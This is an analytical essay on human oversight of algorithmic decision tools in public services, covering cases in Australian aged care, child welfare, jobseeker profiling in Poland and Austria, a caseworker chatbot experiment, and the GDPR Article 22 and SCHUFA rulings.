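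The department's early testing did not settle whether it could safely remove the human override. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the 2023 trial of some 22,000 assessments that the department cites in the tool's defence. It mainly considered whether the data were fit for building a system that would run alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding, and it advised running the system that way for a period before full implementation. The review did not cover whether the system performed well enough to replace a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also noted that assessors had completed very few of the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial. The department has since adjusted the algorithm, so these gaps don't show that the current version is poor, but they make the trial's size a weak argument for removing the override.

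Pressure for change grew during 2026. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, in *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), said that flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices were undermining the programme's aim of helping older people stay at home. In June the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool, but Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that the review would not consider human oversight of the decisions.

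The department introduced a way to correct errors after an assessment, but The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports an expert's criticism that this avoids the deeper questions. Editing helps if a nurse has ticked the wrong box. If every answer is right and the class still looks too low, the nurse can raise it only by changing a true answer. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) describes caseworkers in Ontario who developed complicated workarounds to regain discretion after welfare software had displaced them as decision-makers. Such workarounds may help an applicant, but they make the agency's records less reliable.

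Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, proposed a more direct solution, a bill that would let assessors vary a result that their clinical judgment showed to be inaccurate (HelloCare, 2026). It would also give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment, and require notices to explain how the agency had used the tool. The Senate passed the bill by early July despite the governing Labor Party's opposition, and Rae promised that the government would introduce its own mechanism, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026).

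The government has announced plans to change the law so that a human can intervene when a result is "clearly incorrect", according to the industry body Ageing Australia. The change would cover both funding classes and priority categories. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both mechanisms is due to report in the first half of that year. In an October report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman called for a broader override and found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The first was to provide public access to the rules and algorithms, plain-language explanations and a route to review, and the second was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

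The wording of the new power will determine whom it helps. Ruston's bill refers to an inaccurate result, and the Ombudsman to one that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. A person placed one class too low on arguable facts might meet either of those tests but fail a narrower one that requires the result to be clearly incorrect. One argument for the narrower test is that if assessors could raise any class that seemed low, two people with the same needs might get different funding because one had a more generous assessor. An agency can reduce that risk by requiring assessors to justify each override in writing and by checking for unusual patterns.

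### The effort of disagreeing

A written reason lets a reviewer see why a worker departed from the tool, but it takes time to write. Doyle's worker can approve 10 hours with a click and must write an explanation to grant 16. Suppose the explanation takes ten minutes. She will probably write it if the suggested figure is absurd, but if she thinks 16 hours would be only a little fairer and other applicants are waiting, she may approve the 10. The tool's figure then stands in close cases, whether or not it is better than the worker's.

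The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool reportedly works this way. It recommends cases for officials to act on, and according to press and campaigners' accounts, officials must give a written reason to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. That detail is unconfirmed. *The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024) reports that the Home Office does not routinely disclose its use of these tools to the public or to the people affected, which makes such details hard for outsiders to check.

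Research on policing shows that a small amount of paperwork can change what officials do. Hausman cites work by Mummolo on the New York City Police Department, which began requiring officers to document street stops more fully. Officers made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband. The extra effort seems to have discouraged the stops with the weakest grounds. Requiring reasons can therefore improve decisions, provided that the requirement applies to the choice that most needs restraint. If IPIC has the reported design, officials have to give reasons for disagreeing with the software but not for agreeing with it, even when they agree too readily.

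An agency could ask officials for a reason whether they follow the software's recommendation or reject it. This would treat both choices equally, but it would slow down every case and might fill the files with stock phrases. The agency could instead require extra work only for the choice that could harm the person. In US disability claims, examiners must explain any finding that a claimant is less restricted than a medical opinion indicates. Canada's immigration department, as Schwarzmann notes, bars tools that automate refusals. Both rules protect the applicant from a bad result, whereas penalising officials who disagree with the software makes its recommendations harder to challenge.

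### What reaches the worker

Software can also influence a worker by sorting people or summarizing their records before the worker forms a view. Public employment services use prediction tools to sort jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment. *The Automated Welfare State* cites a study of the tool in Flanders, Belgium, which found that jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times as likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk. The consequences depend on whether the label leads to voluntary training or to compulsory activities and the threat of lost benefits.

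A tool's influence also depends on how much authority the caseworker has to overrule it. The chapter contrasts Australia, where the jobseeker tool leaves caseworkers little scope to change a person's initial group, with Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, where caseworkers keep ultimate control. A caseworker who knows why someone lost a job may correct a poor prediction, although human assessments also misclassify people.

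A summary poses a different problem because the worker may not know that anything is wrong. In 2025, the Home Office published its evaluation of a language model that summarised asylum interviews. The tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case, a substantial gain given the long backlog. But 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. At that rate, an agency with 40,000 cases a year would produce 3,600 faulty summaries.

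Not all of those faults would affect a result. A caseworker may need only a few minutes to find a missing reference, but a wrong date could make a truthful applicant look inconsistent. The pilot's figure also combines errors that a caseworker could notice with errors they could find only by checking the transcript. Reading the full transcript every time would catch more errors, but would use up much of the time the agency bought the software to save.

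## Measuring how far workers rely on a tool

An agency can find out with little effort how often its workers' decisions match a tool's recommendations, because software can log both. People can easily cite this rate for or against the tool, but it does not measure what the workers would have decided on their own, which takes more effort to find out.

### Four measures

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's recommendation, and the override rate is the share in which the worker departs from it. When a tool recommends yes or no, the two rates add up to 100 percent, so each can be calculated from the other.

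Suppose a tool recommends refusing 200 benefit claims, and workers refuse 190 of them and approve the other 10, an agreement rate of 95 percent. A critic could call this rubber-stamping, and a defender could reply that the workers and the tool looked at the same evidence and usually drew the same conclusion. The tool changed 5 decisions if the workers would have refused 185 of the 190 without it, and 80 if they would have refused only 110, but the agency's log is the same in both cases.

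The switch rate can tell them apart. A worker gives a first answer, then sees the tool's output, and the agency counts how often the answer changes. Assume that the workers would have approved the 10 overridden claims without the tool as well:

| | Tool changes 5 decisions | Tool changes 80 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends refusal | 200 | 200 |
| Worker's first answer is also refusal | 185 | 110 |
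| Worker's first answer is approval | 15 | 90 |
| Worker switches to refusal | 5 | 80 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% |
| Switch rate when worker and tool first disagree | 33% | 89% |

An agency could also divide the switches by all 200 claims, which gives much lower rates of 2.5 and 40 percent, so it needs to state which version it uses. Both versions cover only the claims the tool recommended refusing. A worker with doubts may have approved some of the other 800 claims because the tool did not flag them.

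For amounts, such as hours of care, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a worker in Marian Doyle's agency thinks an applicant needs 16 hours a week, sees that the tool suggests 10, and settles on 13. The weight given to the tool's advice is (13 − 16) ÷ (10 − 16), or 0.5. A worker who ignores the tool scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1. The measure is undefined when the worker's first answer equals the tool's. An average of 0.5 could mean that every worker moves halfway to the tool's figure, or that half of them copy it and half ignore it. In the second case, an applicant's hours depend heavily on which worker handles the case.

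The switch rate and the weight of advice both require the worker's answer from before they saw the tool's output, which workers don't normally record. Asking for it may itself change how they behave, since someone who has just recorded an answer may feel inclined to defend it. The alternative is to hide the output in a random selection of cases and compare the two groups. Workers can then follow their usual routine, but the comparison shows only the effect on the group, not which applicants got a different result.

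None of these measures shows whether the workers were right to rely on the tool, since following good advice improves a decision. Research on automation bias therefore distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people disregard a tool that would have helped them, often because they have seen it make a mistake. Researchers can distinguish sensible reliance from these errors only if they have cases in which they know the tool is wrong.

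### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Such cases arose from a software fault in Pennsylvania. Workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a score from 1 to 20 using hundreds of items of administrative data. If the tool rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it shows a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without investigating. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores for some families.

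*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) first described what happened. A later manuscript by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, with nearly the same title, gives a fuller analysis. It compares 12,680 reports from before the launch with 10,946 from after it, allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation.

The tool clearly influenced the workers. After the launch, the investigation rate rose from 65 to 77 percent among reports that deserved a flag according to the correct score, and fell from 61 to 49 percent among the rest.

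Yet the workers did not follow wrong scores blindly. When the displayed score was too low, they investigated more often than for families with the same correct score and no error. These investigations led to services more often, which suggests that the workers had noticed real risks. When a flag should have appeared but didn't, they investigated about as often as when it did appear. But when a flag appeared by mistake, they investigated more often, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such reports, so this is at most a hint of automation bias.

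The fault did not affect families at random, and the affected families may have differed in ways that the workers could see but the researchers could not. Most of the errors were also small, so a worker who missed a flag had usually still seen a high score. The workers could consult the details of the call and the correct records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether staff trained after the launch would do as well. An agency that cites its experienced workers as a safeguard may lose that experience as they retire.

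The county's data also show how much a result can depend on the comparison. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier study with corrected data from the county. If the county had simply investigated every child with a high score, it would have investigated 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 percent, a gap of 7.1 points.

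That finding was almost the same as in the original study, but another reversed. The first analysis found the tool alone 4.5 points more accurate than workers with the tool, while the second found the tool alone 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can settle which is better. Accuracy here means how well each predicts what the tool was built to predict, and workers may have other aims.

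Some of the racial gap in the tool-only scenario could arise because it involves more investigations overall. Fogliato and colleagues kept the total constant and still found a larger gap for the tool alone. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 66 percent of reports involving Black children and 51 percent of other reports, while workers with the tool investigated 62 and 53 percent. Before the launch, workers had investigated 68 and 59 percent, which is the same 9-point gap. So the workers prevented the tool from widening the disparity, but adopting the tool did not narrow it. An agency that publishes only the comparison with the tool alone leaves out the comparison with decisions before the launch, which matters more to Black families because it shows whether anything changed for them.

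### Influence without agreement

*Better Together?* reports a trial in Colorado that found fewer injuries among children whose caseworkers could see a risk score. It is stronger evidence than the Allegheny studies because the researchers assigned access to the score at random. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate. For some families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the household's past contact with child protection. Consulting it was optional, and they did so in at least 73 percent of those cases.

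Access to the tool's score changed which children the teams chose to investigate. Those they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than the equivalent children in the control group, so the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Anyone who judged the tool's influence by how closely decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that it had none, because children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than children with low ones, and access to the score barely changed that.

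A possible explanation comes from the meeting notes, in which teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a concern was new or old. The score summarised the family's history, which may have freed workers to think about what had changed. The score appears to have helped most in complicated cases.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The fall in a combined index of harm was barely statistically significant, and the 21 percent fall in injury admissions narrowly missed significance. The trial took place in one mostly white county. Even so, it shows that a tool can affect decisions by directing workers' attention.

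### Overrides in Polish job centres

In Poland, by contrast, job centre staff almost always agreed with the software, at least on paper. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used it to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. The software calculated a score from 24 pieces of information, some of them answers that staff had selected from a list during an interview. It then proposed a group, which staff could accept or change.

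Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that staff changed the tool's result in just under 1 percent of cases. In later figures, the share was still below 4 percent.

The staff did not necessarily trust the software. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent thought the system should change. AlgorithmWatch reports that most staff lacked the time to consider each result in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. Like Doyle's worker, they also had to justify changing a result but not accepting it.

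The low rate doesn't prove that workers obeyed the software either. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff so rarely contradicted software they disliked. They found that some worked around it without openly correcting it. A worker could, for example, choose interview answers to get the person into the group the worker wanted. The log would then show agreement, although the worker had effectively made the decision. Nobody knows how common this was, so workers could have controlled the outcome in well over 4 percent of cases.

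Practice also varied between offices. In many areas the computer's answer was final, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same scheme, argues that research had concentrated on people's mental limitations and neglected their circumstances. It groups the influences on oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This affects the remedy, since training staff to be more sceptical won't help much if they have no time to check a result and expect a reprimand for changing it. (Austrian courts have had to consider how independent job advisers are of a comparable score.)

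### Experiments with judges and civil servants

The idea of automation bias owes much to 1990s research on airline pilots, who sometimes relied on automated warnings and stopped looking for problems themselves. Later studies reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues found that complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance, and that people rely less on automation when they expect to answer for their decisions. Studies of officials have produced less consistent results.

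Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, randomised whether a judge in Wisconsin saw a risk score when deciding on release before trial. The score made little difference to the judge's decisions overall. As *Better Together?* points out, the experiment involved only one judge, and judges differ greatly in how far they follow such scores.

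Some of those differences are related to race. Fogliato and colleagues describe work by Albright on a risk score that judges used in bail decisions. Judges in whiter counties followed its recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Neither pattern would have been visible in a single override rate for the whole court system.

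People calculated Maryland's sentencing recommendations by hand, and their errors provided another natural test. Bushway and colleagues found that judges became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. By contrast, the US immigration officers whom Hausman studied accepted advice to detain and often rejected advice to release. Because both groups responded differently depending on the direction of the advice, an agency needs separate figures for advice that favours the applicant and advice that goes against them.

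Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three Dutch survey experiments. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. Automation bias would have led them to follow the algorithm more than the expert, but this did not happen in any of the experiments, including the last, which involved 1,345 civil servants.

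The second experiment, with 904 participants, did find selective adherence. People followed a prediction more often when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made these civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last once people forget the scandal.

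These experiments also compared an algorithm's advice with a human adviser's, rather than with no advice. A civil servant could defer heavily to both and show no automation bias by this test. The findings are evidence against greater deference to computers than to people, but they don't show how much a recommendation on the screen changes a decision.

### When a language model is wrong

The Home Office pilot of asylum summaries counted faulty summaries and minutes saved, but those figures don't measure how often caseworkers would have noticed a fault. A more recent American experiment came closer to measuring this by deliberately giving caseworkers wrong answers. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food assistance and other benefits but don't decide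 who is eligible.

Between May and July 2025, each of the 125 participants answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food assistance rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance so they could vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53 to 100 percent.

Workers answered 49 percent of the questions correctly on their own and, on average, 70 percent with suggestions. Their accuracy ranged from 57 percent with the worst chatbots to 76 percent with the best.

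The averages hide the effect of the chatbot's wrong suggestions. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a wrong suggestion to show, unaided workers were right 38 percent of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 percent, and a wrong one cut it to about 19. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where accuracy fell from 75 percent to about 30. Many of those workers would probably have answered correctly without a suggestion, so knowing the rules protected them only weakly.

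These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps. On easy questions, workers were right 85 percent of the time with a correct suggestion and 30 percent with a wrong one. Unaided, they were right 75 percent of the time, so the chatbot must be right about 81 percent of the time for them to do as well with it. On hard questions, where unaided workers were right only 22 percent of the time, it needs to be right only about 17 percent of the time. The first estimate rests on four easy questions, but the contrast is large. An agency might do well to offer such a chatbot for obscure rules and discourage its use for routine ones.

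The workers could barely tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following the suggestions about 70 percent of the time, and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. An agency that saw 70 percent agreement in its log would therefore learn almost nothing about whether its workers were catching mistakes.

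Workers also ignored good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly. Language models have improved since the experiment, but the results do not depend on the quality of any particular model because the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves. As models improve, wrong suggestions become rarer and ignoring right ones does more harm.

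The test was artificial in some ways. Gosciak and colleagues asked the workers not to look anything up, whereas in an office they could open the policy manual. More than a third failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because distraction is part of the job. Government eligibility staff have more training in these rules and might resist more of the wrong suggestions.

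Similar patterns appear outside social services. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who used chatbots to search for information. Those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Changing workers' trust through training is therefore a poor goal unless they also have some way to check the tool's output.

Workers may also stop using a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes an evaluation of a benefits chatbot through a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 percent, but use tended to decline during the pilot. A tool may have little influence simply because workers seldom open it. In that case, the agency should say so and keep checking how often workers use the tool, because use can rise again.

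### Can people do the checking?

Many laws assume that a person will catch the software's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that call for some form of human oversight. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means. Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make faulty tools look safe and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to frontline workers.

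The Los Angeles experiment, published four years later, supports the first part of this. Its caseworkers were poor at noticing when the output was wrong, which is the task that oversight rules assign to people. The Polish case supports it in a different way, since staff who doubted the software still let nearly all its results stand.

Some evidence suggests that people can oversee algorithms. In Allegheny County, workers investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, and the families' later need for services suggests the workers were right. In Colorado, workers with a score made better choices than workers without one, and the researchers estimate that they also did better than the score alone would have.

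The conditions differed in ways that probably matter. Workers in Allegheny and Colorado had information that the tool lacked, especially the content of the new allegation. Colorado's teams discussed each case and faced no penalty for ignoring the score. The Los Angeles workers had only the question, the suggestion and their memory, and the Polish staff were short of time and worried about their supervisors. No study has varied all these conditions systematically, so it isn't clear which matters most. But the pattern suggests that people can check a tool when they have independent evidence and the freedom to act on it.

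A defender of Green could fairly object that Colorado shows people and software working well together, which is different from people catching the software's errors. Allegheny is more direct evidence of error-catching, and it comes from an accident that researchers studied afterwards. Success in one office also doesn't justify assuming that another will succeed.

Green's proposed remedy does not depend on the blanket claim. Before adopting a tool for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. However, the best evidence comes from real use. The Colorado researchers could not have run their trial if the county had needed its results before turning on the tool. To be workable, the remedy would have to permit limited pilots, with an end date and protection for the people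 whose cases are included.

### Before an agency calls the influence slight

Doyle's agency could start by hiding the suggested hours in a random selection of files and comparing the awards. A small trial that finds no significant difference can't establish that the influence is slight, because small effects take many files to detect. Suppose the agency normally refuses a fifth of applicants and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a change at the usual level of significance. It would need about 450 files in each group if the refusal rate rose by eight percentage points, but more than 25,000 if it rose by one point.

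The refusal rate can stay the same even when different people are being refused, so the agency could also ask workers in a smaller sample to write down their own figure before they see the tool's. It could then calculate the switch rate and the weight of advice, which it should report separately for cases in which the tool suggests more than the worker's figure and cases in which it suggests less. Breaking the results down by office, worker and group of applicants would reveal the kind of uneven compliance that Albright found among judges.

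The agency can measure whether workers catch mistakes only if it knows where the mistakes are. It could plant errors in practice files, such as a summary that omits the physiotherapist's note about the shower, and count how many workers find them in the time they would normally have. Practice files avoid putting real applicants at risk. The log should also record whether workers opened the original documents and whether they changed any answers after seeing the score. Recording those changes would expose workarounds like those in Poland.

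The agency should decide what counts as a slight effect before it sees the results, and express the limit as a number of people as well as a percentage. With 40,000 applicants a year, split evenly between the two groups, it could not reliably detect a one-percentage-point increase in the refusal rate within a year. Across all applicants, that increase would mean 400 more refusals annually.

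## Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". An agency needs a specific legal justification to automate such decisions. If its decisions fall outside Article 22, the agency must still follow the GDPR's general rules but doesn't need that justification. The regulation does not require the agency to measure how far a tool changes its decisions. Whether Article 22 applies to a tool like the one in Marian Doyle's case depends on whether the worker's approval counts as part of the decision.

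### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: an organisation makes a decision about a person, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health or chance of finding work from data about them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. A cut in someone's home care would easily meet the third condition.

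A solely automated decision is lawful only under one of three exceptions:

- It is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and also protects the person's rights and interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, the person affected can at least demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use health data and other sensitive information.

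A benefits agency will usually need the second exception, a law that permits the automated decision, because applicants have no contract with the agency and someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. Many agencies have no such law.

That gives them a strong reason to keep a person at the end of the process. Suppose Doyle's agency were in the EU. On a literal reading of "solely", the worker's click on the 10-hour figure would take her case out of Article 22, because a human took part. The agency could automate every other step and still owe her none of the article's protections. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation paper from the Dutch authority, repeats the guidelines' warning that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must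 be more than "a token gesture" (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

The guidelines settle the case of a worker who approves everything without reading it, but they are less helpful when a worker looks at the file and then accepts the tool's figure nearly every time.

One argument for reading "solely" narrowly is that agencies have always used tables, calculators and checklists, and a rule that treated every use of them as a forbidden automated decision would be unworkable. An Austrian court adopted a narrow reading in 2020, holding that Article 22 concerned only decisions made without any human intervention and did not limit profiling as an aid to a human decision. In 2023, a ruling by the EU's highest court made that position much harder to defend.

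### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells the score to banks and other businesses. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA had not refused the loan, and the bank had made its own decision, so on the literal reading neither had made a solely automated decision.

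The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on 7 December 2023 that there was one. It took the three conditions in turn:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, and it was automated.
3. The score affected the applicant significantly, because the bank's action drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost every case.

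So the calculation was itself an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibited it unless an exception applied. The Court added that Article 22 sets out a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

Its main reason was practical. If the score were only a preparatory step, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the credit agency, because the agency would not have made a decision. The bank might owe the applicant an explanation but could not give one, since it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

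After SCHUFA, whether a decision is "based solely" on automated processing depends on how strongly the person making the final decision draws on the output, not merely on whether a person is involved. The Court set no percentage, and the finding it relied on ("almost every case") is an agreement rate. It doesn't show how many of those applicants the bank would have refused anyway. The Court didn't need to address this because it accepted the German court's findings of fact, but an agency defending its own tool will certainly raise it.

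Agencies can also point out that SCHUFA involved three parties. A public body that runs its own tool both calculates the score and makes the decision, so it can answer the applicant's questions itself and the gap does not arise. This distinction is reasonable where explanations are concerned, but it does less to address the Court's other worry that organisations could get round Article 22 by splitting a decision in two and calling the first half preparation.

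Doyle's 10-hour figure looks like the kind of score at issue in SCHUFA. The worker approves it unless it seems absurd, so her decision draws strongly on it. A nurse rates the tasks, and the agency could argue that this makes the process partly human, but the software alone converts the ratings into hours.

The SCHUFA ruling is harder to apply to the one-page summary of Doyle's hospital records. The ruling concerned a probability value, whereas the summary changed her result without making a prediction or recommendation. Treating the summary as a "decision" would require reading the ruling much more broadly.

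### The right to an explanation

If a decision falls under Article 22, the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know why.

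The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

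A good explanation for Doyle could be a single sentence: if the nurse had recorded that Doyle needed someone beside her in the shower, Doyle would have scored 21 points and received 16 hours. Her daughter would then know which answer to challenge without consulting the scoring manual.

The right has a precondition that can be hard to meet. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided on 11 June, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered the case of a man who had asked a credit agency to explain its score. A mail-order company had looked up his score in April 2019, and companies of that kind could automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court thought that possibility was enough for the right to apply. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside because nobody had established that a particular decision about him had drawn strongly on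 the score.

This has some logic, since an explanation of a decision presupposes a decision. But the person asking is often badly placed to prove that the decision drew strongly on a score. Someone who applies for benefits will at least have a letter recording the result, but the agency holds the information about what the worker did with the score.

### Austria's algorithm for jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, spent five years in litigation over this point. In 2016 it began developing the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) to help its advisers judge jobseekers' prospects. It started a pilot at the end of 2018 and planned to make the tool compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021.

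AMAS calculated the probability that a person would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. According to Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the Supreme Administrative Court's judgment in the case, it used ten inputs:

- age group
- gender
- country group (a grouping of states)
- education
- health impairments
- care responsibilities
- occupational group
- previous career
- the regional labour market
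- how long the person's case with the AMS had lasted

The tool took no account of motivation, addiction, debts, housing or a person's capacity to help themselves. Its three-point scale for education distinguished only compulsory schooling, an apprenticeship and a school-leaving diploma, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

The resulting probability placed each jobseeker in one of three groups, which affected the help they could expect:

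| Prospects | Support |
|---|---|
| High | Emphasis on quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Intensive support, with every available service |
| Low | 90 to 95 percent of support measures, but no expensive specialist training |

The AMS wanted to spend its money on the middle group, where it thought the money would make the most difference. That policy is defensible. The measures closed to the low group are also a small share of the total, but an expensive course may be the one thing that would improve a particular person's prospects. A 54-year-old woman with a bad back, for example, might have a specialist qualification that the three-point scale cannot record. If AMAS places her in the low group, her access to retraining depends on whether the adviser notices that qualification.

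The data protection authority banned the processing in a decision that the Supreme Administrative Court dates to 16 August 2020. (VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a translated news agency report, gives 19 August.) The ban was to take effect on 1 January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then.

The authority gave two main reasons. First, profiling creates new information about a person, so it thought a public body needed a law expressly allowing it, and the general employment service law did not. Second, it considered AMAS an automated decision under Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final say to advisers, but thought that those guidelines did not bind the AMS, that nobody could review compliance with them, and that an adviser might simply adopt the result in individual cases.

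The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020, in the ruling that took the narrow view of Article 22. The authority had argued that consultations had become so short that advisers would routinely adopt the calculated value. The court treated this as a separate question of whether the AMS enforced its own rules, and declined to consider it.

The Supreme Administrative Court waited for the European ruling in SCHUFA and overturned this judgment two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. Unlike the authority, it held that the AMS could lawfully process the data in general, because the employment service law listed the permitted data and described the task clearly enough. But Article 22 requires a law that permits the automated decision itself and protects the people affected, and the employment service law had no such provision.

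The case therefore depended on whether AMAS played a decisive role in determining the group. The advisers' final say did not settle this, because the bank in SCHUFA also had the final say. The instructions and training did not settle it either, the court reasoned, because AMAS could be decisive even if they showed that the grouping did not rest on it *alone*. The lower court had made no findings about how advisers were to use the result, what else they considered, or how much weight those other factors had. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for a hearing on those points.

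### What the court knew about the advisers

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. This time it considered the advisers' role in detail and found their involvement "not merely formal, but rather substantive", in PPC Land's translation. It relied on a set of safeguards, each of which could be checked against evidence of what advisers actually did:

| Safeguard | What the AMS provided | What would show that it worked |
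|---|---|---|
| Interview first | Advisers spoke to the jobseeker before settling the assessment | Advisers' own views, recorded before they saw the value |
| Training | Advisers learned to look for factors outside the tool, such as debts or housing | How many planted errors trained advisers caught |
| Power to correct | Advisers could change the value, sometimes had to, and the software could not change it back | How often they changed it, and for whom |
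| Monitoring of corrections | Offices tracked changes so that they could step in if advisers accepted results routinely | What offices did when they found few changes |
| Explanations and checks | Advisers could see why the tool had chosen a group and ask a designated colleague to check it | How often they did either |
| Complaints staff | Each office had an ombudsperson | How many complaints led to a new group |

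These safeguards are serious, and several are better than those in the Polish scheme. Polish staff had to justify changing the computer's result, whereas Austrian advisers had to write something down when a jobseeker disagreed with them, which gave them a reason to listen. Austrian advisers also had information that the tool lacked. Having such information seems to have let child-welfare workers in Allegheny County notice when a displayed score was too low.

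The interview was a limited safeguard because, although it came before the adviser's final assessment, the adviser may already have seen the score. The facts set out in the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's judgment describe the result as a starting point for the conversation, and the guidelines required advisers to discuss the calculated prospects with the jobseeker. An adviser who has already seen a "low" score may use the interview to look for reasons that explain it.

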